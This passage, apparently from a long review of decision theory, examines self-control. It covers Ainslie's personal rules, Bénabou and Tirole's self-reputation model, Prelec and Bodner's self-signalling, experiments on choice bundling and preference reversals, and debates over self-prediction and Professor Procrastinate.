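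Both patterns are stable, but a single lapse can move an agent from steady resistance to steady yielding. If the first agent gives in at its fourth choice, perhaps because it is ill, its expectation falls from 0.87 to 0.22. The signal strength at the next choice is only about 0.36, so the agent yields again, although it values the rewards as it did before. It would have to resist three times in a row, each time against its present preference, before the rule could motivate it again.

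For this reason, Ainslie argues that nobody can predict a person's choice from her incentives alone. A shift in how she expects herself to behave can sharply change her motivation, and she may not be able to foresee the shift herself. He suggests that this uncertainty is the basis of people's experience of free will. He acknowledges that the present choice's role as a test case is hard to study experimentally, and he relies mainly on thought experiments to support it.

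### "Just this once"

A personal rule puts the later rewards at stake only if the person counts her present choice as one the rule covers. When she says "just this once", she exempts the choice from the rule. If the worker can watch a second episode today because it is Friday, and still expect to stop after one on all other days, she loses very little by yielding today.

Ainslie imagines an alcoholic who reasons that drinking on New Year's Eve would not make her expect to drink during the rest of the year. The danger is that she could later make the same excuse for her birthday, a friend's birthday or Saturdays. She stays sober on 364 days out of 365 if New Year's Eve is the only exception, but on six days out of seven at most if every Saturday gives her an equally good excuse. She has no rule if she can find an excuse whenever she wants a drink.

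An exception is therefore credible only if the person has good reason to expect that she won't extend it. "Only on New Year's Eve" is fairly credible, because the date comes once a year and she cannot move it. But she could easily extend "only after a hard day", because she decides how hard the day was at the moment when she wants a drink.

A bright line is a boundary that is hard to reinterpret in this way, such as the one between some drinking and none. Dieters and spendthrifts have no equivalent because they must eat some food and spend some money, so they can always replace one limit with a slightly looser one. Ainslie cites figures showing that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, but only five per cent of overweight dieters lose weight long-term. These figures fit the explanation, but they are weak evidence for it because overeating differs from smoking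 and drinking in many other ways.

Ainslie uses the same idea to explain why groups for recovering addicts advise their members to admit that they are helpless. An addict who trusts her willpower may allow herself a few exceptions, hoping to keep enough credibility for the remaining choices. If she instead believes that any exception will make her lose control, she sees her entire sobriety at stake in each choice. People may experience their firmest commitments as facts about their character, as when someone thinks "I am not the kind of person who gets drunk".

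### Behaviour as a record for later selves

The size of the changes in x in the numerical example was only an assumption. An agent that revised its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, could not make changes of that size. If it gave its present choice the same 0.70 probability of resistance, it would expect, before learning anything, that its confidence would fall to about 0.6 on average. Bénabou and Tirole think Ainslie does not clearly explain why a lapse today should make another more likely tomorrow. They propose that a person forgets how strong her past temptations felt, so she has to judge her willpower from what she did.

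The players in the model are the same person at different times. In each of two periods, she first chooses between an easy option worth a and an attempt at something demanding, such as a day without cigarettes. If she makes the attempt, she later faces a craving. She can then persevere, with disutility c, and receive a delayed benefit B, or give up and receive a smaller delayed benefit b.

She gives too much weight to the present at both points. When she decides whether to make the attempt, the easy option seems worth a/γ, and during the craving the discomfort of persevering seems to be c/β, where γ and β are at most 1. Her strength of will is β, which can be high or low. She discovers β during the first craving but cannot recall it in the second period. If she gave up, she remembers the lapse with probability λ. If she forgets the lapse, she cannot tell it apart from having persevered.

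Bénabou and Tirole look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each self does what is best for her given her beliefs and what the later selves will do, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Nothing remains to protect at the end of the second period, so a strong-willed person perseveres there and a weak-willed person gives up. She therefore makes the second attempt only if her confidence, meaning the probability she gives to being strong-willed, is at least ρ*, where

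ρ*(B − c) + (1 − ρ*)b = a/γ

In the first period, a weak-willed person is willing to persevere if

c/β − (B − b) ≤ λ × (V⁺ − V⁻)

The left side is how much worse persevering seems than giving up. V⁺ is the value of the second period to her if she remembers no lapse, and V⁻ is its value if she remembers one. The right side is therefore what she expects to lose by damaging her reputation with herself. The original condition also discounts the second period, but this version leaves out the discounting.

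Suppose that a = 8, b = 12, c = 6, B = 26, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, and that β is 0.5 for a strong-willed person and 0.4 for a weak-willed one. The easy option seems to be worth 16, and ρ* is 0.5. During the craving, persevering seems like a loss of 15 to a weak-willed person and brings an extra benefit of 14, so she would give up if there were no second period. But if she remembers a lapse, she won't try again and will get 8 instead of 12. She has a 50 per cent chance of remembering, so the expected loss from giving up is 2, which is more than the 1 she would gain.

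What she does depends on her confidence at the start:

| Initial confidence | What a weak-willed person does in the first period |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Makes the attempt and perseveres |
| 0.4 | Makes the attempt and perseveres one time in three |
| Below one third | Takes the easy option |

Weak-willed people usually give up when their confidence that they are strong-willed is 0.4. A clean record therefore raises her confidence from 0.4 to 0.5, which is just enough to make her willing to try again. If weak-willed people always persevered at this level, a clean record would leave her confidence at 0.4. She would not try again, so she would gain nothing by persevering.

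Self-control can survive here even though the series has a known end, contrary to the backward-induction argument. A weak-willed person will certainly give up in the second period, but she is still better off making the attempt than taking the easy option, because b is greater than a. She will make the attempt only if her confidence is high enough, so she has a reason to persevere in the first period to maintain that confidence.

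Bénabou and Tirole also considered a model closer to Ainslie's repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the person knows her willpower and the game never ends. They rejected it partly because such games have infinitely many equilibria, and because the person could respond to a lapse by agreeing with herself to forget it and start again. In their own model, a remembered lapse changes what she believes about her willpower, and she cannot restore that belief just by deciding to.

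External precommitment can interfere with this process. If someone forces the person to persevere in the first period, she learns nothing about her willpower. Her confidence stays at 0.4, and she won't try in the second period. Without the constraint, after a clean record, she would have tried again half the time. Ainslie had similarly reported that children restrained largely by parental pressure grow up to use fewer internal controls.

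### Excuses, rigidity and lapse districts

A person sometimes has a good reason to give up, such as an illness. Bénabou and Tirole add this possibility by letting the cost of persevering be either low or high. In the cases they consider, a strong-willed person always perseveres when the cost is low, and a weak-willed person always gives up when it is high. The other two cases produce four possible rules:

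| Rule | Strong-willed person, high cost | Weak-willed person, low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives up | Gives up |
| Flexible | Gives up | Perseveres |
| Bright line | Perseveres | Perseveres |
| Compulsive | Perseveres | Gives up |

The flexible rule is often the best because it allows for real hardship and otherwise requires self-control. But it works only if the person can later tell whether the hardship was real. She may be able to keep a flexible rule if she can always tell, and high initial confidence makes this easier. If she can never tell, she can explain away a lapse on an easy day by remembering the day as a hard one, so the flexible rule is no longer an equilibrium. Whether an exception is credible depends on both how rare the circumstances are and what evidence of them will survive.

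When excuses are hard to check, weak-willed people persevere less. Strong-willed people may become more rigid, because giving up for a good reason would look too much like weakness. They may even persevere when, in a calmer moment, they would judge it not worth it. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this could explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, and that such people might be better off if they could forget their lapses. The model shows how this behaviour could arise, but it is not clinical evidence that the behaviour does arise this way.

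Keeping a journal can strengthen a person's self-control by making lapses harder to forget, even if she never writes one down. Bénabou and Tirole show that if an honest entry takes little effort and a convincing lie takes more, she may record her successes and leave the page blank after a lapse, which she has no wish to record. When she later finds a blank page, she treats it as bad news.

A lapse can also lower a person's confidence in her self-control in unrelated activities. She can limit the damage by treating one activity as hopeless and giving up on self-control there. Ainslie calls such an area a "lapse district", after the vice districts that some cities tolerate. For example, someone might stop trying to exercise so that her failures there do not make her doubt that she can finish her work. If she connects all her rules instead, she has more at stake in each choice, but one failure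 can undermine every rule.

### Signalling to oneself

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person's present act is a signal to her later self. In Prelec and Bodner's *Self-signaling and self-control* (2003), she receives the signal as soon as she acts. Their model has two players within the same person at the same moment. One chooses, and responds to θ, an underlying disposition such as the strength of her temptation. The other is her conscious mind, which does not know θ and learns about it from what she does.

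Her total utility from an act x is

u(x, θ) + w × [E(V | x) − E(V)]

Here u is the ordinary utility of the act and V is the value she places on having a particular disposition. E(V) is the value she expects before she acts, and E(V | x) is the value she expects after seeing herself do x. The difference is the good or bad news she gets from the act, and w is the weight she gives that news.

In equilibrium, a person chooses the act with the highest total utility and interprets it correctly. She treats an act as evidence only of dispositions that would lead someone who also wants good news about herself to choose it. Prelec and Bodner give the example of a person who takes her 25-cent donation as proof of her altruism. She would be mistaken, because even someone who did not care about the poor would give 25 cents for such good news.

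In one application of the model, a person does not know whether his temptation comes from a lasting inclination or from the attraction of the moment. The strength of the temptation is the sum of the two, each of which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. His net benefit from yielding is this sum minus a fixed harm. If the harm is 2/3 and he doesn't care what his choice signals, he yields whenever the temptation is above 2/3, so he resists about 22 per cent of the time.

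Now suppose that he wants to have a weak inclination, that V is 1 minus the inclination's strength, and that w is 1. His threshold for yielding rises to 1, and he resists half the time. Resisting then implies an average inclination of 1/3, and yielding implies one of 2/3. Because yielding is evidence of a stronger inclination, it lowers the expected value of V by 1/3 compared with resisting, which equals what he would gain by yielding to a temptation of strength 1.

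This person corresponds to Prelec and Bodner's Tom, who dislikes the inclination itself. They compare him with Harry, who cares only about how often he will yield in the future. With these numbers, Harry has the same threshold. He expects to resist two-thirds of the time later if he resists now, and one-third of the time if he yields now, so his signal strength is 1/3.

A higher threshold affects the two men differently. Harry's forecast improves whatever he does, because a high threshold means that he will seldom yield. Tom's view of himself gets worse even if he resists. Nearly everyone would resist at that threshold, so resisting is little evidence of a weak inclination, while a lapse is evidence of a very strong one. Prelec and Bodner argue that this can lead people to adopt "always" and "never" rules that they keep out of fear. For instance, failing to wash would convince a compulsive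 hand-washer that her hands are dirty, though washing does not make her sure that they are clean.

The model can also produce preference reversals without hyperbolic discounting. Suppose Tom decides in advance what to do about a temptation that has a one-in-four chance of arising. Yielding to even the strongest possible temptation is worth only a quarter of 4/3, or 1/3, to him at that point. The bad news from planning to yield would outweigh that, so he resolves to resist. If the temptation does arise, yielding may be worth as much as 4/3, and he may abandon the resolution.

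Prelec and Bodner acknowledge that this is not a complete theory of self-control. A person in their model maximizes her total utility without inner struggle. The wish for good news can also work against a person's long-term interests. Someone might refuse to join a dating service because joining would feel like an admission of failure, even though it would help him meet a partner.

### What a causal decision theorist can accept

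A causal theorist can accept Bénabou and Tirole's model. Persevering affects what the person will remember, which affects her confidence and therefore whether she tries again. If she always forgot her lapses, a weak-willed person would have no reason to persevere. In the numerical example, persevering is worthwhile only if she has at least a 25 per cent chance of remembering a lapse. During the craving she knows how strong her will is, so only her later self learns anything about it from her act. EDT and CDT therefore agree about what she should do.

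In Ainslie's account, a causal theorist can count only a lapse's effect on later confidence and, through it, on later choices. But this effect may be large. In the example with two stable outcomes, the agent that started at 0.60 yielded because its signal strength was only 0.55. If it had resisted once, its expectation would have risen to 0.70, and it would have resisted in all ten later choices. It would have given up 10 for later resistance worth 17.1. An agent that understood this feedback could therefore have a reason to resist under CDT that its own forecast left out. This would not help an agent that had already fallen to 0.15, because one success would raise its expectation only to 0.36 and it would yield at the next choice.

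A causal theorist can accept Prelec and Bodner's model if the person wants to think well of herself, because her act causes the belief and the belief gives her pleasure. But Tom and Harry both think their inclinations are fixed, so if Tom wanted to have a weak inclination, rather than believe he had one, resisting would gain him nothing under CDT.

The causal reason to protect one's reputation with oneself also depends on incomplete self-knowledge. A person who could remember exactly how strong her will was during earlier cravings would not need to infer it from her behaviour. Her later self would learn nothing new about it from remembering a lapse, so a weak-willed person would lose this reason to persevere.

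## What experiments show about choices made as a series

In Ainslie's theory, people resist temptation more when they see a choice as one of a series. Psychologists have tested this by linking choices in two ways. In some experiments, a single decision settles every choice in the series. In others, people remain free to choose each time, but the experimenter tells them that their current choice predicts their later ones.

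Only the suggestion tests whether people treat the present choice as evidence of their later choices. Imposing one decision on the whole series is a form of external precommitment, because the experimenter removes the later choices. Imposing it can still show whether people and animals add up the rewards in a series, as Ainslie's theory also requires.

### One decision for the whole series

A hyperbolic discounter should become more patient when one decision covers enough choices. The agent that chooses every five days between 60 now and 100 a day later prefers the 60 by 10 when it considers the present choice alone. If it has to decide for five choices at once, waiting gains it about 11.0 in the four later ones, so it picks the 100 every time. If it decides for only four, waiting gains it 9.3 in the three later ones, so it still takes the 60.

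Ainslie describes a test of this kind that Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello ran with undergraduates in 2001. They used an auction to find the smallest early payment that each student would prefer to a larger late one, then offered five such choices several days apart. Some students made each choice separately, while others made one choice that fixed all five. Those who chose once for the whole series were much more likely to choose the larger, later payment. They found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

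Rats also become more patient when one choice determines a series of rewards. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One delivered 25 to 150 microlitres of sugar water immediately, and the other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, each press brought the chosen reward once. In the other half, it brought that reward three times in a row, with the same delay each time. When the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, the rats chose the delayed reward more often if it came in threes. The effect was strong in the first half of the experiment (F = 31.9, p < 0.001) and weaker in the second (F = 7.0, p = 0.03). Rats presumably have no personal rules, so the result suggests that delayed rewards add up without reasoning about precedents.

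Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, described bundling as a known way to increase preference for larger, later rewards. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, tested 302 cigarette smokers and found that bundling increased the weight they gave to delayed losses more than the weight they gave to delayed gains.

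### Telling people that one choice predicts the next

Kirby and Guastello told a third group of students that their present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time", but still let them choose freely on each occasion. These students took the larger, later payment more often than students who heard no suggestion and less often than those who chose once for all five occasions.

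The evidential argument predicts this order if the students partly believed the suggestion. Choosing once for the series guarantees that the later choices match the present one, so it has the same effect as a signal strength of 1. A suggestion only makes a match more likely. With four later choices, the agent in the example would resist only if its signal strength were above 0.91, so a suggestion would have to be very convincing to change its choice. A suggestion could more easily sway students who had less to gain by yielding.

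In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011), Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues repeated the three conditions with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. Participants made four choices, two weeks apart, between a smaller sum in one day and a larger sum in ten days. According to Ainslie, they expected between four and six choices, so they could not be sure that any of the four was the last. Smokers became more patient under both the suggestion and the imposed series, and the effect grew with experience. Non-smokers did not become more patient under either condition. Hofmeyr and colleagues had expected non-smokers to benefit less, reasoning that non-smokers already tend to see such choices as a series.

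The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* found four bundling experiments, three of which reduced discounting. Two of the four included a suggestion, and the review reports that it worked in both. But in the Cape Town experiment it worked only for the smokers, and there were only 30 of them across three conditions, or about ten in each. So the evidence that a suggestion increases patience is much weaker than the evidence for an imposed series.

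### Indulging now and expecting to resist later

Seeing a choice as part of a series can also make people less patient. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, asked people to choose between a tempting option and one with greater long-term benefits. They told some participants to expect a similar choice later, after a week in most experiments and after a month in the one involving money. The table gives the percentage who picked the tempting option in each of the five experiments.

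| Tempting option | Alternative | People compared | Expected one choice | Expected to choose again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowbrow film | Highbrow film | 80 | 57.5% | 80% |
| Lowbrow magazine | Highbrow magazine | 60 | 53% | 83% |
| Large cookie | Plain fat-free yogurt | 60 | 57% | 83% |
| Large cookie | Plain fat-free yogurt | 80 | 47.5% | 70% |
| 100 rupees at once | 175 rupees in two weeks | 132 | 37% | 64.5% |

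Khan and Dhar's explanation is that people feel less guilty about indulging now because they expect to choose well next time. In the first cookie experiment, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how guilty the cookie would make them feel. Ratings averaged 3.2 among those who expected to choose a snack again and 4.6 among those who expected only one choice. Expecting to choose a film the following week did not significantly change participants' guilt or their choice of snack.

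These expectations are often too optimistic. In a separate test with magazines, 67 per cent of women predicted that they would take a highbrow one the following week, but only 36 per cent of a comparable group did so when the time came.

The experiment in the table's second row also allows a rough estimate of signal strength. Women who did not expect a second choice received one anyway a week later, and two-thirds of them switched. Assuming 30 women in each group, Khan and Dhar's percentages imply the following counts:

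| Group | First choice | Women | Chose highbrow the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected one choice | Highbrow | 14 | 6 |
| Expected one choice | Lowbrow | 16 | 12 |
| Expected to choose again | Highbrow | 5 | 4 |
| Expected to choose again | Lowbrow | 25 | 10 |

Among women who expected only one choice, the signal strength was 6/14 − 12/16, or about −0.32, so resisting was evidence of yielding the next week. Among those who expected to choose again, the signal strength was 4/5 − 10/25, or 0.4, though only five of these women resisted the first time. The samples are too small to settle much, and the figures describe differences between women rather than what any one of them should have expected of herself. But they show that the third step of Ahmed's argument, that resisting now is evidence of resisting later, can be false.

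Khan and Dhar also tested a suggestion like Kirby and Guastello's. They told some participants that anyone who chose a cookie today would probably choose one next week, because the situation would be the same. Of those who expected to choose again, 90 per cent took the cookie without this suggestion and 53 per cent with it. Of those who expected only one choice, 47 per cent took the cookie.

The suggestion therefore removed the excuse that a second choice had given people, but it did not make them more patient than people facing a single choice. Kirby and Guastello's result may have the same explanation, since their comparison group also knew the choices would recur. This does not refute the evidential argument, because it gives people little reason to resist in so short a series.

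In the experiment with rupees, expecting to choose again changed the behaviour only of people with high self-control. The share of them who took the immediate sum rose from 21 to 64 per cent. Among people with low self-control, it was 70 per cent for a single choice and 65 per cent for a repeated one. The experiments were all fairly small and came from the same two researchers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

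The effect resembles moral licensing, in which people treat past good conduct as permission to indulge, except that here people need only expect to behave well. Ainslie writes that a person who has been good, or expects to be, may demand less of herself. But if seeing a choice as part of a series can either strengthen or weaken resistance, his theory needs to specify when each will happen. Khan and Dhar's results suggest that the effect depends on whether people believe their present choice predicts the next one.

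### Whether people switch as the reward comes near

The case for resisting also assumes that people's preferences reverse, and the usual evidence for this is indirect. In one study by Keren and Roelofsma, 82 per cent of people preferred the smaller of two sums when it was available immediately, but only 37 per cent did when both sums were delayed by a further 26 weeks. They gave their answers at a single time, and no one waited 26 weeks to see whether the same people would change their minds.

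Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, explain why the two tests can differ. A boy who needs money for his girlfriend's birthday in three weeks may prefer $100 now to $110 in four weeks. He may also prefer $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26 weeks, because both dates fall after the birthday. His answers look inconsistent, but he need not change his mind about either pair as time passes.

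Read and colleagues asked people to choose in advance between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and then to choose again when the smaller reward was due. In the first experiment, 128 people in Britain made choices on four successive Tuesdays, including one between £20 within a day and £21 in a week. In the second, 201 people in the United States chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five. Three weeks later, they could choose again between $20 within the hour and $21 in two weeks.

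The table compares their results with those of three earlier studies. Ainslie and Haendel offered patients in a substance-abuse programme a sum on Friday or 25 per cent more on Monday. Sayman and Öncüler used a similar design with business students. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked people to choose between fruit and junk food, first a week ahead and again just before eating.

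| Study | Switches towards the immediate temptation | Switches away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel | 26 | 4 |
| Read and van Leeuwen | 70 | 5 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, Britain | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, United States | 19 | 20 |

From their own experiments, Read and colleagues estimate that between 43 and 58 per cent of switches in the wider population would be towards the smaller-sooner reward. They suspect that group discussion in the two earlier studies with money pushed the patients towards cash for the weekend and the business students towards the larger sum. The patients' first choices were also not binding, so the patients may have given them less thought.

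Some defenders of hyperbolic discounting reply that people remembered their first choices and wanted to be consistent. Read and colleagues answer that many people did switch, but equally often in each direction. Another reply, drawing on Ainslie and Strotz, is that people have learned to be consistent about money, even though their underlying discounting is hyperbolic. This could be true, but it makes hyperbolic discounting hard to test with money, because supporters can attribute consistent choices to learning.

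The snack study suggests that physical temptation is different. Read and colleagues discuss economist George Loewenstein's theory that sights and smells arouse an appetite whether or not the reward is close in time. Someone who planned to eat fruit might change her mind when she smells bacon, even if the bacon would take longer to prepare. The evidential argument can still apply to her if she wants bacon now and fruit on later occasions. But how much she values those later occasions would depend on how she discounts when her appetite isn't aroused, so the thresholds calculated from hyperbolic curves might not apply.

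### Resolve, suppression and habit

People can also resist temptation without resolve, which here means treating the present choice as a test case. They may use suppression, which means keeping their attention off the temptation or reducing the value they give it. They may also resist out of habit, without weighing the options. These explanations are hard to separate because successful resolve may eventually become effortless and look like a habit.

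Ainslie cites a study of Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and report that abstaining that day takes little effort. It should feel harder if they were mainly suppressing a craving. They may find it easy because their rule is so firm that they no longer consider breaking it, or because abstaining is a habit tied to the Sabbath routine.

The psychologists Mark Muraven and Roy Baumeister compare willpower to a muscle that tires with use. People who have just done an unattractive task often show less self-control on the next one. Muraven later found the same drop in people who only expected a demanding task, and Ainslie concludes that they run short of willingness rather than strength. But willpower could still be a limited resource, since people might save it for a task they know is coming.

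Choices between payments may not require self-control. Van Baal, Walasek and colleagues, in *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*, argue that self-control involves an inner conflict caused by temptation, and that a person can feel this conflict whichever reward they choose. A student who takes the larger payment may feel no temptation to take the smaller one. If so, bundling may change how she adds up money without making her better at resisting a cigarette.

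### Testing whether people signal to themselves

One thought experiment that Ainslie uses to support his theory comes from John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Refusing this cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary. Ainslie concludes that she has a reason to refuse only if her future smoking is still in doubt.

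Khan and Dhar's second cookie experiment resembles this case. They told some participants which snack they would receive the following week, which left them no later choice:

| Expectation about next week | Chose the cookie now |
|---|---|
| Will receive a cookie | 42.5% |
| No mention of next week | 47.5% |
| Will choose again | 70% |
| Will receive yogurt | 90% |

Participants with an open choice next week took more cookies than one of the groups whose next snack was fixed and fewer than the other. They should have taken the fewest if people resisted mainly to protect their expectations about later choices. Participants seem to have responded to how healthy they expected next week's snack to be, rather than to whether they could predict it from today's choice. The comparison with the smoker is imperfect, however, because a yogurt next week can partly make up for a cookie today, and one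 more snack gives a person much less to protect than a lifetime without cigarettes.

Suggesting to participants that today's choice predicts later ones is a closer test of self-signalling, but the suggestion can increase patience in other ways. It may lead people to think about the total they could earn, or to choose what they believe the experimenter wants. To check whether participants treat their choice as evidence about themselves, a researcher could ask how likely they are to resist later if they resist now, and how likely if they yield now. If self-signalling explains the effect, the suggestion should widen the gap between the two answers, and people with a larger gap should resist more often.

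Even that result would not show that people reason as EDT recommends, because a choice they remember can also set a precedent for later choices, which matters under CDT. To tell the theories apart, an experiment would need participants who expect to forget their choice but still regard it as a sign of how they will choose later.

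## Whether a deciding agent can predict its own later choices

To use the evidential argument, an agent has to estimate how likely it is to resist later if it resists now, and how likely if it yields now. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent cannot sensibly predict a choice while making it. In his phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. If he is right, and if his point also covers later choices, no deciding agent can have the probabilities that the evidential argument requires.

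### Betting on one's own decision

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing between options is never certain which one it will take, and the strong thesis is that it assigns no probabilities at all to taking them. Levi defended both, with some changes of wording.

His argument for the strong thesis measures an agent's probabilities by the bets it would accept. If an agent thinks 45 is a fair price for a bet that pays 100 when an event happens, its probability for the event is 0.45. Suppose that an agent values resisting at 8 and yielding at 5, and that someone offers it a bet that pays 10 if it resists. The agent controls what it does, so it can choose the bet and the act together:

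| | Takes the bet at price C | Declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Resists | 18 − C | 8 |
| Yields | 5 − C | 5 |

At any price up to 10, taking the bet and resisting is at least as good as any other combination. The agent should therefore be willing to pay 10 for a bet that pays 10, which would mean it is certain to resist. But by the weak thesis, yielding isn't an option for an agent that is certain it won't yield. Only rational options would then be left, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent should have probabilities for its options.

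Rabinowicz objects that the agent would pay 10 only for the bet and the act together. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Likewise, an agent that has any doubt about whether it will resist has a reason not to buy the bet by itself. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that this doubt cannot arise, because taking the bet and resisting is a single option that the agent can choose. If the agent considers the bet by itself, it is no longer deciding whether to resist.

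Rabinowicz and Levi disagree less than this exchange suggests. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, since the offer of a bet gives it a new reason to choose one of them. He concludes that bets are a poor measure of probability in such cases, not that the agent has no probabilities. Levi accepts that the agent could have probabilities for its options, but thinks they would be useless because it couldn't use them to work out what those options are worth. Wolfgang Spohn, who also defended the strong thesis, pointed out that an agent chooses the act it likes best, whatever probability it had given that act.

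Rabinowicz answers that an agent may have good evidence about its choice before it deliberates, and that it doesn't lose this evidence when it starts. Having probabilities for its options can also save the agent effort, since it need not think long about an unattractive option that it will almost certainly reject. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rebuts many of the arguments for the thesis that a deliberating agent must have no such probabilities, and suggests further uses for them. Vavova reports in *Deliberation and prediction* that Hájek also thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory. These replies make the thesis hard to maintain. Levi's claim that the agent doesn't need these probabilities to choose is more plausible.

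### From the present choice to later ones

Levi thought that an agent can predict its own later choices just as it predicts other people's, and that the thesis does not rule out such predictions in general. At t1 the agent cannot yet choose between the options it will have at t2, so it may assign a probability to choosing each one, and these probabilities may depend on what it does at t1. A sophisticated chooser needs only forecasts of this kind.

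But the strong thesis does reach some later choices indirectly. Let r be the probability that the agent resists now, and x the probability that it resists next time. As before, p and q are the probabilities of resisting next time after resisting and after yielding now, and d is p − q. Then

x = r × p + (1 − r) × q

which is the same as

r = (x − q) / d

If p is 0.8, q is 0.2 and x is 0.65, then r is 0.75. An agent that had p, q and x would therefore also have r, a probability for its present choice, which the strong thesis rules out. Rabinowicz notes that the thesis therefore extends to every event that depends probabilistically on a present option. Under the thesis, the agent can have an overall forecast of its next choice only if d is zero, in which case resisting now is no evidence about what it will choose next.

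This weakens the evidential argument less than it might seem, because the agent needs only p and q to check whether d exceeds G / W, the condition for resisting. Levi and Rabinowicz agree that an agent can evaluate its options by probabilities conditional on each act, even if the acts themselves have no probabilities.

It is less clear how the agent could arrive at p and q. In the earlier example, the agent was equally likely to be steady or impulsive, and the two types resisted 90 and 10 per cent of the time. Together, these figures imply a probability of 0.5 that the agent resists now, which is the choice it is still making. Levi makes the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. The usual description gives the probability of each choice conditional on the prediction, but the agent needs the probability of each prediction conditional on its choice. To convert one into the other, it needs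 probabilities for the predictions, and these fix a probability for its own choice. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, described this way, is not a proper decision problem.

An agent that accepts the strong thesis could still work out p and q before it starts to deliberate and keep only those two figures. It could also estimate them directly from what it did in the past after resisting and after yielding. Rabinowicz also mentions a milder reading of the thesis, under which a person can switch freely between predicting and deciding but can't do both at once.

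### Predicting a decision and making it

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that a person can be certain what she will decide and still have the decision to make, because predicting and deciding involve different questions. Someone who predicts that she will lose a match considers evidence about whether she will lose, such as her opponent's skill, while someone who decides to lose considers whether to lose and looks for reasons in favour of losing. Both come to expect to lose, but the reasons that bear on one question can't settle the other.

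Hieronymi illustrates this with an example in which neuroscientists put a chip in a person's brain and tell her that they will make her go for a walk at lunchtime. She may believe them completely. But to walk intentionally, she must also decide to walk, and believing that she will decide is not the same as deciding.

Levi's weak thesis would require an agent who is certain what she will decide to lose that certainty before she could decide. Hieronymi doubts this. Suppose a woman's close friend is sure that the woman will decide to adopt a child, and the woman trusts her friend's judgement. She has not yet decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to set the prediction aside, and if anything she becomes more confident that her friend was right.

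This example depends on separating what is certain from what is beyond a person's control. If someone has a 30 per cent chance of a genetic illness that she can't prevent, it makes no sense for her to decide whether to have it, even though the outcome is uncertain. For the woman who expects to adopt a child, the outcome is certain, but only because she will decide to bring it about. A worker who is sure that she will watch a second episode would therefore be wrong to treat it like the illness, because even if her forecast is well founded, it would come true only through her choice.

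Hieronymi also allows a forecast to serve as a reason. A potential whistle-blower may go ahead partly because she is confident that she won't back down later, and her steadiness makes the act more likely to succeed. In the evidential argument, the act is a sign of steadiness but may not cause it, so Hieronymi's distinction does not settle whether an agent should count that sign as a reason to act.

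### Planning around a predicted failing

A problem arises when a person predicts she will do one thing but thinks she should do another. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to write a review. Ideally, he would accept and write it. But he habitually puts things off, and if he accepts he will not write it, which is worse than declining and letting someone else do it. Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0.

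Actualists hold that what he should do now depends on what he would actually do later, so he should decline. Possibilists hold that it depends on what he could do later, so he should accept, since nothing prevents him from accepting and then writing the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a similar case, in which someone could be pleasant at an ex-partner's wedding but would get drunk and ruin it.

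Each view has an unwelcome result. Possibilists tell Procrastinate to take the step that will lead to the worst outcome, while actualists excuse him from a duty because of a fault he could overcome. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, whose 1986 paper is the source of much of this debate, tried to reduce the difficulty for actualists. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they evaluate an option by what the agent would do after adopting it, but add that the relevant set of options depends on the question. Procrastinate should decline if the question is whether to accept, but if the question is which whole course of action is best, the answer is still to accept and write the review.

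The same dispute applies to the worker on her coffee break at t1. Like a sophisticated chooser, she watches nothing if she plans around what she would do later, but if she plans around what she could do, she watches the first episode and intends to stop after it.

Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne take a position between sophisticated and resolute choice in *Self-Prediction and Self-Control* (2018), their chapter in the volume edited by Bermúdez. They reject the sophisticated chooser's certainty that it will lapse. According to Pettigrew's review, they also object that resolute choice is available only to people with perfect self-control, who are rare. In their account, the agent treats its later choice like any other uncertain event and weights each outcome by its probability.

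If Procrastinate would write the review with probability p after accepting, accepting is worth 10p and declining is worth 6, so he should accept if p is above 0.6. When p is 0, he should decline, as the sophisticated chooser does, and when p is 1, he can count on himself to carry out the best plan. *Probabilism* defends a compromise between actualists and possibilists in ethics that also uses probabilities, and connects it with the idea that the future is open.

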